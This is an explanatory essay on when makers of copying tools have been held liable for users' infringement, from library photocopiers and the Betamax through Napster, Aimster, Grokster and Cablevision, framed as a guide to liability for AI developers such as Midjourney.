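# What the history of copying technology predicts about liability for AI developers

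## What does it mean to hold a toolmaker responsible for what users do?

Toolmaker liability is the law on when a company must pay for wrongs that other people commit with its product. A toolmaker is anyone who makes or runs a device, program or service that others can misuse. Many of the best-known disputes concern copyright, the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute a work. Authors, studios and record labels have fought over photocopiers, tape decks, video recorders, file-sharing programs and internet connections. AI raises the same question for more kinds of harm, because a user can get a model to draw a studio's character but can also use one to injure somebody or break into a computer.

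If a man records a film from television and keeps the cassette, the studio that owns the film could sue him. It could also sue the company that built the video recorder, the shop that sold it or the agency that advertised it. Universal and Disney brought such a suit in 1976 over Sony's Betamax recorder. The caption of the trial court's opinion, Ferguson's *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of America* (1979), lists eight defendants: two Sony companies, four retailers, the advertising agency Doyle Dane Bernbach and one individual, William Griffiths.

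Now suppose the man asks an image generator, a program that turns written requests into images, for "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". It gives him a downloadable picture of the *Star Wars* character. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) gives this request as an example from the two studios' case against Midjourney, which runs such a service. Disney could sue the man or Midjourney, and possibly others, because more parties help make an image generator than a tape recorder. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the stages. Somebody compiles existing works into a training dataset, somebody trains a model on it, somebody may train the model further for a special purpose, and somebody puts it into a service that the public can use.

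A developer trains an AI model and releases it or offers it as a service. A deployer builds a model into a product or uses it on other people. One company can be both. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer, so the developer may never learn that a user has generated a particular picture.

### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrongful act, and secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's. When a man records a television programme on a Sony machine, he makes the copy, so Sony can be only secondarily liable, and only if his copying was wrongful. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), Judge Richard Posner read the Betamax case as making it lawful to record a programme and watch it later. He considered building a library of tapes infringement, much like borrowing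 a library book and copying it for one's own shelf. On his reading, the man infringes if he keeps the cassette, but not if he watches it and then tapes over it.

The line is harder to draw with the picture. The man typed four words, and Midjourney's computers produced the image from a model that the company had trained. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) therefore treats Midjourney as the direct infringer. The studios plead secondary liability only in the alternative, in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the copies. Anderson, in a note for a New York University law journal, doubts that direct claims over outputs will work because developers probably lack volition, the deliberate act of copying that courts look for. This disagreement matters because most of the law on recorders and file-sharing concerns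 secondary liability, and a developer that infringes directly gets little protection from rules that courts made for people who merely supply tools.

### Three forms of secondary copyright liability

The US Copyright Act contains no standard for secondary liability. Federal judges built one from older common-law principles and analogies to patent law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Lower courts applied the forms of secondary liability below until March 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) narrowed contributory infringement to toolmakers who induce infringement or sell something tailored to it.

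Contributory infringement is secondary liability for helping or encouraging someone else's infringement. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa 2026) traces the usual wording to a 1971 appeals ruling, which covered anyone who, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes" to it. A plaintiff thus had to show that someone infringed and that the defendant knew and materially helped. An agency that knowingly advertised infringing works met the test.

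The requirements of knowledge and contribution were both open to dispute. Judges disagreed on whether a defendant had to know of particular infringing copies or only that some customers infringed. Posner held that a defendant who takes steps to avoid finding out counts as knowing. Courts never quite settled how much help is "material" either. Anderson describes the inquiry as depending on the defendant's role in the whole process of reproduction.

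Under the staple article rule, selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller liable for its misuse, just as a hardware shop is not a burglar's accomplice merely because it sells crowbars. Sony won the Betamax case in 1984 on this basis.

To establish vicarious liability, the plaintiff had to show that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. The defendant did not have to know about the infringement. This rule grew out of employers' liability for their employees, and courts extended it to others, such as the owner of an entertainment venue where performers played music without permission. Anderson contrasts the employer with a landlord who neither supervises the tenant nor gains directly from the infringement, and who is usually not liable.

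Sony and Midjourney differ on this test. Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it. Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney can refuse any request, can block subscribers, already stops its service from producing violent or nude images, and earns more from subscribers who generate more. This creates an awkward incentive, because safeguards require the ability to supervise users, which is also half of what a plaintiff must prove. Anderson makes a similar point, that an ongoing relationship with users lets an AI developer ship improvements but may also expose the developer to liability for what those users do.

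Inducement is deliberately encouraging others to infringe, by words or conduct. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object by clear expression or other affirmative steps. Those steps include advertising an infringing use or teaching customers how to infringe. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough on its own, but once a plaintiff proves the purpose, the product's lawful uses no longer protect the maker from liability. A video recorder advertised with a shelf of pirated films would fall under this rule even if most buyers only wanted to record the news.

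Some lawyers count only two forms, since the 1971 wording already contained "induces" and Anderson thinks inducement may be best understood as a class of contributory infringement. Inducement is still worth treating separately, because a maker can avoid it by being careful about what it says and does, whereas the older knowledge test could make a silent seller liable for ignoring a complaint.

### Liability for harm, and two substitutes for lawsuits

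Outside copyright, secondary liability often takes the form of aiding and abetting. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 case but not with its reasoning, gave the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot a person. The person who supplied the gun may be liable for the shooting even without wanting it to happen. Knowing only that some customers will misuse a product falls well short of that certainty, so an injured person has good reason to accuse the toolmaker of a wrong of its own, such as selling something that was too easy to misuse. That is a claim of direct liability, even though a user did the damage.

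Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A grocer who leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning is negligent toward a customer who slips on it, but one who mops it up at once probably is not, even if a customer still slips.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. A demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall pays for the wall even if its engineers laid the charges perfectly. The neighbour has to show that the blast caused the damage, but not that the firm was careless.

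A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, so every unit has it. Plaintiffs often prove one by showing that a safer design was feasible. If an electric heater tips over, stays on and starts a fire, its design is defective if a cheap cut-off switch would have prevented the fire. Anderson would apply this test to copyright and ask whether an AI developer failed to use reasonable filters or testing.

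Legislatures have also written rules that replace or soften these lawsuits. A safe harbour protects a company from liability, usually if it meets certain conditions. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a video-sharing site can qualify if, among other things, it removes a clip after the copyright owner complains and has a working policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Ignoring the conditions is not itself illegal, but a site that does so has to defend itself under the ordinary rules.

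A levy is a charge on devices or blank media, and a collecting body distributes the proceeds to rights holders. The buyer of a blank cassette pays a little extra, whether he plans to tape hit songs or his daughter's piano practice. In *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation*, the law professors Lemley and Reese (2004) argue that a levy makes enforcement much cheaper but has the drawback of taxing legal uses along with illegal ones.

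### Why plaintiffs go after the maker

A studio gains little by suing one person who has copied its work onto a cassette. It does not know he has the copy, he could not pay much, and a judgment would remove only his copies. Lemley and Reese found the same problem in file-sharing, where infringers numbered in the tens of millions, lawsuits were expensive, and many of the people sued would owe or could pay very little. Posner borrowed a phrase to describe suing infringers one by one, calling it "a teaspoon solution to an ocean problem". Infringers are hard to identify even online, because an internet address leads to an account that a whole household, coffee shop or college dormitory may share.

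Toolmakers are few, easy to find and often rich. US copyright law increases their potential liability because a copyright owner can choose statutory damages without proving any financial loss. These damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A toolmaker held liable for the wilful infringement of a thousand songs therefore faces damages of as much as $150 million.

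The power to change the product may matter more than money. Disney and Universal ask the court to forbid Midjourney to offer its image service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". The measures they describe are rejecting requests for their characters and screening the finished images. Midjourney reportedly had nearly 21 million subscribers in September 2024. One order would change what all of them could make, which suits against individual subscribers would not do.

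The main argument against suing makers is that it also affects lawful uses. A court judging one infringer can separate his lawful copying from the rest, but a ruling on the tool permits or condemns both together, as Lemley and Reese object. Copyright owners have little reason to care about the lawful uses because they earn nothing from them. Posner worried about services for which detecting infringement would be very burdensome. A provider that cannot estimate its damages might close or fall under the control of the copyright owners. Judges have tried to strike a balance by considering a toolmaker's knowledge, control, profit and purpose, and a toolmaker that wants to stay out of court has something different to do or avoid under each.

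### What a prediction from this history would be

We can use past cases to make predictions by identifying a regularity in them and checking it against AI rulings and bills. One testable claim is that courts are more likely to hold a toolmaker liable if it can still control the tool after the sale. This claim applies to both tape recorders and image generators, and an AI ruling could contradict it. "AI developers will lose" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the facts on which they would lose or the kind of legal claim.

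Even a reliable historical pattern can break. In 2026 the Supreme Court appears to have dropped a standard that, by Ochoa's account, appeals courts had used for more than fifty years. Congress can replace a rule at any time, and a federal law may also override state laws on the same matter (preemption). The type of harm may matter too. Money can replace a lost licence fee, and judges who tolerated some piracy for the sake of a useful machine may be less tolerant when a user gets hurt.

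Predictions about safeguards need more evidence than predictions about who wins in court. If a maker lost in court and later added a filter or a copy lock, one still has to show that the legal rule caused the change, and that customers, competitors or a business partner would not have brought it about anyway.

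## How did courts treat machines sold outright, from the photocopier to the VCR?

Copyright owners sued over the photocopier before the video recorder. At first they sued the libraries that had installed photocopiers rather than the manufacturers. Courts in Australia, the United States and Canada ruled differently on much the same library practices.

### Photocopiers in libraries

On 28 September 1973 Paul Brennan, a graduate of the University of New South Wales, took a book of short stories from the open shelves of the university library and copied one story twice on a self-service machine to create a test case. The Australian Copyright Council had apparently instigated the plan or at least supported it. The book's author, Frank Moorhouse, learned of it afterwards and agreed to sue. In a 1975 judgment published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the High Court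 of Australia held that the university had infringed Moorhouse's copyright by authorising Brennan's copying.

The Australian statute made it an infringement to authorise someone else's unlawful copying, and judges had long taken "authorise" to include sanctioning, approving or countenancing an act. Justice Jacobs reasoned that the university had given readers an open invitation to copy by providing books and copiers with no real limit on their use. To him, it hardly mattered whether the staff knew of any infringement. Acting Chief Justice McTiernan agreed, which made this the majority view. Justice Gibbs reached the same result by looking at what the university had failed to do. In his view, someone authorises infringement if he controls the means of copying, has reason to suspect that people will use them to infringe, and does not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

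The university had printed a copyright warning in its library guide, put notices on the machines and told attendants to watch for people who used a machine for too long. But the notices quoted a section of the Copyright Act about copies made by librarians, not by readers. A student who had been there for three years testified that she had only ever seen the attendants maintain the machines. Gibbs called the lack of an adequate notice the "fatal weakness" in the university's case. He also thought there was little evidence of infringement, since Brennan's was the only unlawful copy proved and readers had borrowed the book only three times in about twenty months. The court therefore declared that the university had authorised Brennan's copying but refused to make a wider declaration.

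Australia then amended its Copyright Act. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *University of NSW v Moorhouse [1975] HCA 26* (2014), a library no longer counts as authorising infringement if it displays a notice of the relevant provisions near the copier. Congress gave American libraries similar protection in 1976. So the law did give libraries a reason to adopt a safeguard, but a weak one, since a library that has put up the notice has little further legal reason to care what its readers copy.

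In the American photocopying case, the medical publisher Williams & Wilkins sued the US government because staff at federal medical libraries were photocopying articles from its journals. The court had to decide whether this was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the user takes and the effect on the work's market. In 1973 the U.S. Court of Claims ruled that the copying was fair use, stressing that the libraries existed solely to advance and spread medical knowledge and that medical science would suffer if the copying stopped. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1975 and issued no opinion on the dispute, which left that ruling in place.

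In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), legal publishers sued the Law Society, which regulates lawyers in Ontario, over copying at its research library in Toronto. Staff there photocopied legal materials on request, and patrons could also use self-service machines. The Supreme Court of Canada found the staff service fair because it was for research and because librarians could refuse requests that seemed excessive or had the wrong purpose.

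A sign above the self-service photocopiers warned that some copying might infringe copyright and that the library was not responsible for infringing copies. The Federal Court of Appeal found the Law Society liable, relying partly on Moorhouse and treating the sign as an admission that patrons would break the law. The Supreme Court disagreed that the sign was an admission, and thought that Moorhouse tilted the balance too far towards copyright owners. It said that courts should presume that a person who authorises an activity authorises it only so far as it is lawful. Nobody had offered evidence that any patron had infringed.

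Much of the disagreement is about what to infer when a provider says nothing about what users may copy. Jacobs took silence as permission to copy anything, while the Canadian judges took it as permission to copy lawfully. The facts also differed, since the Toronto sign at least applied to the people reading it. Gibbs left open what he would have decided if the Sydney notices had been adequate. An explanation quoted in Computerworld's *AFACT tactics have origins in 1975 UNSW library case* attributes the university's control to its ownership of the copier and the building, which let it throw people out. The Canadian court held that the Law Society had too little control over its patrons, over what they copied and why, and even over the photocopiers. The finding about the photocopiers is hard to accept, since the Law Society kept them in its own library.

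### The Betamax case

The manufacturer of a photocopier had even less to do with Brennan's copying than the university did. When Universal and Disney sued over the Betamax in 1976, the trial judge, Ferguson, found no earlier case in which a copyright owner had sued the makers, sellers and advertisers of a copying machine. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the dispute by a vote of five to four in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

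The Betamax had its own tuner, so a viewer could record one channel while watching another. A timer let it record while nobody was home, and the pause and fast-forward buttons helped viewers avoid commercials. The studios wanted damages, Sony's profits and an injunction that would stop sales or force Sony to make the machine unable to record copyrighted broadcasts. They sought no relief from viewers, and the one viewer they sued, William Griffiths, was a client of their own law firm. He owned about 100 tapes and would have erased some of the recordings in evidence if the studios' lawyers had not asked him to keep them. In all, the studios proved 32 recordings of their works.

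Both sides surveyed several hundred owners in 1978 about how they used the machine. Owners mainly used it for time-shifting, which means recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used the recorder for time-shifting at least half the time. In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed, and about 82% watched at least as much ordinary television as before.

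Some evidence also favoured the studios. The average owner had between 25 and 32 tapes, and in Sony's own survey owners planned to watch more than 40% of the programmes again. But 55.8% of the owners in the studios' survey had ten cassettes or fewer, so a minority with large collections seems to have pulled up the average. These were also early buyers, and their habits are a weak basis for predicting how millions of later ones would behave.

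Judge Ferguson ruled for Sony in 1979 after a five-week trial. The appeals court reversed him in 1981. It accepted his findings of fact but reasoned that people bought the recorder mainly to copy television and that virtually all television was under copyright. It suggested that Sony might pay a continuing royalty instead of having to stop sales. The Supreme Court heard the case twice before reversing the appeals court.

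### The rule from patent law

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, took the staple article rule from patent law. Under the Patent Act, a company that knowingly sells a part especially made for infringing a patent is liable, but one that sells a "staple article" with substantial lawful uses is not. The exception stops patent holders from controlling the sale of ordinary goods. Without it, the owner of a patented printing machine could sue the people who supply ink to the machine's users.

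Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim. Disney and Universal together owned well under 10% of television programming. If they won, they would decide whether anyone could buy a video recorder, including viewers who recorded only programmes the studios didn't own. He therefore held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use it for legitimate purposes, and then loosened the test: "Indeed, it need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses." He didn't say how much lawful use is enough, because he thought time-shifting plainly met any standard.

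He gave two reasons why time-shifting was lawful. The first was that many copyright owners did not mind it. Representatives of the major sports leagues testified that they had no objection, as did Fred Rogers, producer of the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*. A public television station in Los Angeles published a guide telling viewers which programmes they could tape. Of the 107 programmes in its spring 1978 edition, 62 allowed some home taping and 21 allowed it without restriction.

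Stevens also held that recording the studios' own programmes was fair use, even though they objected. Because home taping was private and non-commercial, he presumed it fair unless the studios showed some meaningful likelihood of harm to the market for their works. Copying a whole programme would normally count against the copier, but the studios had already invited the viewer to watch all of it free. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far, and their experts conceded that time-shifting without building a library of tapes would cause "not a great deal of harm". Ferguson had also found that ratings companies could count a household that was recording a programme, so the studios might gain from a larger audience.

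The majority never ruled that keeping a library of tapes was fair use. Posner's later view that keeping one infringes does not conflict with the result, because the VCR had a substantial lawful use, which was all Sony needed.

### The four dissenters

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justices Marshall, Powell and Rehnquist, disagreed with the majority about fair use before he turned to Sony's responsibility. He thought the doctrine was mainly for productive uses, in which a scholar, critic or teacher adds something for the public, and that a viewer who tapes a film adds nothing. For unproductive copying, he would have required the copyright owner to show only a reasonable possibility of harm, because nobody can prove what a new technology will do to a market. He also found a harm that the majority had discounted, because people willing to pay for recorders and tapes would probably have paid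 the studios something for the convenience, and that money was going to Sony instead.

Blackmun then proposed judging the maker by how people actually use the product, not by what it can do. If a significant portion of the use is lawful, the maker is not liable. If virtually all of it infringes, the maker may be liable, because nobody would buy the machine for its lawful uses alone and the maker is knowingly profiting from infringement. Ferguson had declined to find what percentage of home recording was legal, so Blackmun would have sent the case back for that finding. He thought the majority's word "capable" made contributory infringement meaningless, since "only the most unimaginative manufacturer" would fail to think of some lawful use.

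The two tests are similar in that both protect a machine that many people use lawfully. Blackmun conceded that if time-shifting was fair use, Sony would win under almost any definition of contributory infringement, so the word "capable" made little difference in the Betamax case. It would matter more for a product whose lawful uses were mostly hypothetical.

Blackmun also accused the majority of confusing liability with remedy. Stevens worried about taking recorders away from people who used them lawfully, but a court could find Sony liable without banning the machine. It could order a royalty on sales, like the levies some European countries already imposed. Blackmun also suggested that Sony might be able to build a recorder that let broadcasters jam the recording of particular programmes.

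### The twin-deck tape recorder

British courts dealt with a similar question without finding that the machines' main use was lawful. Amstrad, a consumer electronics company, made machines with two cassette decks that let buyers copy tapes at home, and its advertising promoted copying. The British Phonographic Industry, which represents record companies, argued that Amstrad should not sell the machines or, failing that, should not advertise them in a way that encouraged copying.

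In the House of Lords' *C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc* (1988), Lord Templeman accepted that a buyer who copied a record infringed copyright, even if the copy was for private use. Someone copying at home could reproduce a £5 or £10 recording on blank tape costing less than £1, and was almost impossible to catch. In 1984 the industry sold an estimated 40 million recordings, while blank tape sales were about 70 million. Templeman estimated that there were two infringing copies for every authorised one, apparently a rough inference from those sales. Commercial pirates generally used other equipment.

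In 1985 Amstrad asked a court to declare its machines lawful. In *Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc v British Phonographic Industry Limited*, Justice Whitford refused and held that Amstrad was authorising infringement. A few years earlier, in *CBS Inc v Ames Records and Tapes Ltd*, he had cleared a library that lent out records and sold discounted blank tapes, saying that a person does not authorise an act if he "merely enables or possibly assists or even encourages" it without claiming any right to permit it. In *Amstrad v British Phonographic Industry*, the Court of Appeal disagreed with his ruling against Amstrad. It saw no civil wrong without evidence that the company was acting in concert with its customers, but it still refused the declaration because Amstrad might be guilty of a crime.

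The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, found for Amstrad in 1988. It held that authorising copying means granting the right to copy, or purporting to grant it. Amstrad had sold people the ability to copy records, and its advertisement made copying attractive, but it never claimed that it could give them permission. The record companies would have needed to show that Amstrad had induced, incited or persuaded buyers to commit particular infringements, because knowingly helping them to infringe was not enough.

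This narrow reading of "authorise" gave Amstrad at least as much protection as the staple article rule gave Sony. The outcome would have been less certain under Moorhouse. Amstrad had reason to suspect infringement, but Gibbs's test also requires control over the means of copying, and Amstrad gave up that control when it sold the machine.

### Harmful uses and missing safeguards

One awkward consequence of the Betamax rule is that it can protect a product that people use mostly to infringe copyright. Suppose nineteen out of twenty buyers of a machine use it for piracy and the twentieth copies his own home films. If that last use is substantial, the maker is not liable for selling the machine, however much it earns from the other nineteen buyers. Such a maker might be liable under Blackmun's test, but a court would have to measure what people do in private, and the measurement could change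 from year to year.

The maker also gains nothing under the rule by adding a safeguard. A recorder that blocks unauthorised copies and one that doesn't are equally lawful if both have a substantial lawful use. The majority did not consider whether Sony could have reduced infringement cheaply, although the studios had asked for a modified machine and Blackmun had suggested one. Sony's instruction booklet warned that unauthorised recording might be illegal, but its advertisements did not, and the rule gave Sony no reason to add a warning to them.

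Defenders of the rule reply that courts are bad at designing products. Ferguson thought that holding makers liable because they could foresee some misuse would take the law "beyond precedent and arguably beyond judicial management". The facts of the case support him. Some copyright owners allowed taping, some allowed it if the viewer erased the tape within seven days, and others refused altogether. A recorder that blocked every copyrighted broadcast would also have blocked programs whose owners allowed taping, such as Mister Rogers' Neighborhood. Blackmun's jamming device would have left the choice to each broadcaster, but broadcasters would have had to send a signal and manufacturers would have had to build machines that obeyed it, which one order against Sony could not have arranged.

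A royalty is a better answer to Ferguson's objection because it would not have required any redesign. But deciding who should receive the money would have been difficult. The studios owned a small share of what people taped, and some other owners wanted no payment. Blackmun admitted that a court might have to bring more copyright owners into the case. Stevens objected on principle that a royalty would let the studios sell a licence for a machine over which Congress had given them no rights.

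The argument for a clear rule is that a maker has to decide whether to sell a product before any court has ruled on its uses. Ferguson, the appeals court and the Supreme Court disagreed about whether taping a television programme at home was legal, so Sony could hardly have known in advance. The staple article rule removes much of that uncertainty, but it is less clear than its defenders suggest because Stevens never said how much lawful use is substantial.

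These replies seem persuasive for the Betamax, because Sony could not tell one programme from another or change a recorder after selling it. The replies would be much weaker for a maker that could detect infringement cheaply and update its product after sale.

### Lawful uses, control after sale and encouragement

Three facts did most of the work in the cases about people copying for themselves on someone else's machine.

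| Case | Lawful uses | Control when the copying happened | Encouragement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse, 1975 | Lecture notes, private papers, copies for study | University owned the books, copiers and building | Open invitation, according to two of three judges | University liable |
| Sony, 1984 | Time-shifting, the main use | None after the sale | Advertisements suggested taping favourite shows | Maker not liable |
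| Amstrad, 1988 | Some, though infringing copies were very common | None after the sale | Advertising promoted copying but granted no permission | Maker not liable |
| CCH, 2004 | Legal research, with no infringement proved | Too little, according to the court | None, and a sign warned users | Library not liable |

Lawful uses helped Sony but were not enough to save the university, whose copiers readers also used extensively for lecture notes and private documents.

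Control seems to explain that difference better. Stevens distinguished the Betamax from American cases in which the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer. In one, a company with 23 chain stores let someone else run its record departments in return for 10% or 12% of the takings, and the operator sold bootleg records. The appeals court held the company liable in 1963 because it had the power to police the operator, and said the judgment would "simply encourage it to do so". A similar judgment against Sony could not have led it to supervise its customers, since its only contact with them was at the moment of sale.

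These courts left the most room for argument over whether a seller had encouraged copying. In 1911 the Supreme Court had held a film producer liable for unauthorised showings of its *Ben Hur*, partly because it had advertised the film for that use. Stevens distinguished that case because the producer had supplied the copied work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a machine. But Sony's advertisements had urged people to record "favorite shows" and "build a library". Ferguson found no evidence that the advertisements had influenced any of the copying in the case. Blackmun did not think the studios needed such evidence, and would have treated the advertisements as inducement if the taping was unlawful.

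## How did the rule change when makers stayed connected to their users?

Napster, a free music-sharing service, opened in 1999. Unlike Sony, it dealt with its users every time they looked for a song. Record companies could therefore argue that Napster knew more about infringement than Sony had, and could do more to stop it. American appeals courts disagreed for the next 25 years about how much that mattered.

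### Napster and the central index

A Napster user installed the company's software and chose a folder of songs to share. The software sent the names of the files to Napster's servers, which kept an index of everything that currently connected users were offering. When someone searched for a song and picked a match, the servers gave his computer the internet address of the user who had it, and the song passed directly between the two computers without Napster ever holding a copy.

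In July 2000 a trial judge ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the record companies' works. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, Judge Beezer (2001) agreed with most of her reasoning, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both rulings were preliminary, so they concerned who would probably win at trial.

Napster compared its users to viewers who had taped television programmes. Some only wanted to sample an album before buying it, and others already owned the CD and wanted to hear it elsewhere. Beezer rejected the comparison because viewers kept their tapes at home, while a Napster user who listed a song offered it to millions of strangers. As many as 87% of the files on the system may have been under copyright.

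Judge Beezer gave Napster the benefit of the staple article rule, because he thought the trial judge had looked too much at how people currently used the system and too little at what it was capable of. But he thought the rule only stopped a court from presuming that a company knew of infringement because its product made infringement possible. In this case there was direct evidence that Napster knew. The recording industry's trade association had sent it a list of more than 12,000 infringing files, and the same songs were still available after Napster said it had removed the users offering them. One of Napster's founders had also written about the need to stay ignorant of users' real names "since they are exchanging pirated music".

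Under Beezer's rule, an operator is a contributory infringer if it learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it, but not merely because its system allows infringement. He therefore found the injunction too broad, and put the burden on the record companies to identify their works and the files containing them before Napster had to block anything.

Vicarious liability went further because the staple article rule was no defence to it. Napster had reserved the right to refuse service to anyone for any reason, and the music attracted the users its future revenue depended on. It therefore had to police its system without waiting for complaints, but only within the system's limits. Napster could search the file names in its index but could not examine the songs on users' computers.

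Unlike Sony, Napster had a strong legal reason to build a filter. The same reasoning gave the next company a reason to build a system with no index to search.

Napster asked to pay a royalty instead of facing an injunction, much as Blackmun had suggested for Sony. Beezer refused because he thought a royalty would give the company an "easy out" and take away the copyright owners' power to decline to do business with it.

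### Aimster and the cost of prevention

John Deep's Aimster let people swap files through instant-messaging services and encrypted everything they sent, so that Deep could not see what they were exchanging. He argued that he therefore lacked the knowledge required for contributory infringement. Posner treated this wilful blindness as knowledge and compared Deep to a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the hood of his car during the deal. Posner accepted that encryption protects privacy and is not unlawful in itself.

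The record companies argued that the staple article rule should not protect services, because a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can monitor and expel them. Posner agreed that the ability to prevent infringement mattered but did not think it should decide every case, since AOL's ordinary instant-messaging service also carried some infringing attachments. He also thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong to suggest that knowing of specific infringing uses was enough for liability.

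Judge Posner proposed looking at how people actually used the service and what preventing infringement would have cost. He thought of five lawful uses for Aimster, such as swapping songs by new bands that wanted publicity, or downloading music from a CD that the user owned but had left at home. Aimster offered no evidence that anybody had ever used it for any of them. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, and its only income was a $4.95 monthly fee for a club that gave members easy access to the 40 most popular songs.

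Posner added that a file-sharing service with substantial infringement, even if it has lawful uses, must show that eliminating or substantially reducing the infringement would have been "disproportionately costly". Aimster could not show this because it had no evidence that hiding users' files from itself made the service more valuable or cheaper to run. *Aimster and Optimal Targeting* (2007) describes the decision as applying the economic theory of gatekeeper liability, under which a third party is responsible when it is well placed to prevent a wrong.

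A maker that leaves out a cheap and effective filter would lose under this test, so it rewards safeguards more directly than anything in the Betamax case. But it also requires judges to decide what a filter would have cost and how well it would have worked, which is the kind of supervision Ferguson had wanted to avoid. Posner never had to do this, because Aimster offered no evidence of lawful uses to weigh against the infringing ones.

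### Grokster and the evidence of purpose

Grokster and a rival, StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software that needed no central index. Grokster's network kept its indexes on ordinary users' computers, and StreamCast's program, Morpheus, generally passed each search from one user's computer to the next. The Ninth Circuit ruled for both companies, reasoning that they did not know of any particular infringement when they could act on it. A company could apparently avoid the liability Napster faced by designing software that kept it from learning of particular infringements in time to act.

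The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside in 2005. The studios' statistician had found that nearly 90% of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted works, although the companies disputed his methods. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the programs, and the studios had notified the companies of 8 million copyrighted files. But the Court based its decision on the companies' aims.

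Justice David Souter's opinion, which WIPO publishes in full, relies most on the companies' pursuit of Napster's former customers. StreamCast drafted an advertisement warning that Napster would soon charge a fee or shut down and asking, "What will you do to get around it?" Nobody proved that StreamCast published the advertisement, but Souter thought even an unpublished draft could show the company's purpose. StreamCast's chief technology officer also wrote that the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. There was less evidence against Grokster. Its name resembled Napster's, it had arranged for people searching the web for "Napster" to find its site, and it sent out a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted songs.

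Souter also noted that neither company had tried to develop a filter, and that StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring. Both companies sold advertising, so they earned more as use of the software grew, and most of that use was infringing.

Under a footnote in *Grokster*, a court may not hold the maker of a product with substantial lawful uses liable just for failing to take steps against infringement, unless there is other evidence of intent. Leaving out a filter could therefore strengthen a case against a company with incriminating emails, but it could not be enough on its own. *Three Reactions to MGM v. Grokster* (Samuelson, 2006) considered whether courts would later require software developers to include filters, and why the inducement theory might not solve the studios' problems.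 A new distributor could supply much the same software and be more careful about what its staff wrote.

The justices also left open how much lawful use protects a product. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues thought the companies' evidence of lawful use was too weak for them to win without a trial. Justice Stephen Breyer and two others thought it was enough that about a tenth of the files were lawful, since a similar share of the taping in the Betamax case had been authorised. He worried that if courts demanded business plans and forecasts of use, inventors would have to guess how a judge would later weigh them. The remaining three justices took neither side.

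### Cablevision and the question of who makes the copy

In March 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a service that worked roughly like a Betamax, except that the recorder stayed with the company. A customer would choose a programme with his remote control. Cablevision's computers would record it on hard disk space reserved for him and send it to his television on request. Television and film companies sued before the service started. They alleged only direct infringement, and Cablevision agreed not to argue fair use.

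The outcome therefore depended largely on who made the recordings. The trial judge decided that Cablevision did, because it owned and maintained the equipment, chose the channels and had a continuing relationship with its customers. The Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008) reversed that decision. The appeals court compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers. A customer who operates the shop's machine makes the copy himself, but if he hands the book to an employee, the employee makes the copy by a deliberate act. Cablevision's computers responded automatically to the customer's commands, so the customer made the recording.

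Gibbons Law Alert's *Copy Machine or Copy Service?* states that, under the resulting test, a provider is directly liable only if its "volitional conduct" causes the copying. Cablevision also stored small pieces of every programme before anyone had asked for a recording, so no customer could be responsible for that storage. But it held each piece for no more than 1.2 seconds, which the court considered too short to count as making a copy. Playing the recordings back did not infringe either because, as Filewrapper's *Second Circuit* (2008) explains, only one customer's equipment could receive each transmission, so it was not a public performance.

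Under the volition requirement, a service did not become a direct infringer simply because it stayed connected to its users. The requirement did not settle whether such a service could be secondarily liable, which the plaintiffs had chosen not to argue. It was also not easy to apply. According to Gibbons Law Alert, two trial-court decisions in New York soon afterwards seemed inconsistent with each other.

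In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, each through a separate tiny antenna. Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber chose a programme, but the majority held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, largely because it closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had already put under the Copyright Act. Three dissenters would have applied the volition test and ruled for Aereo on direct infringement. Automation is therefore a weaker defence when a service resembles a business the statute already covers.

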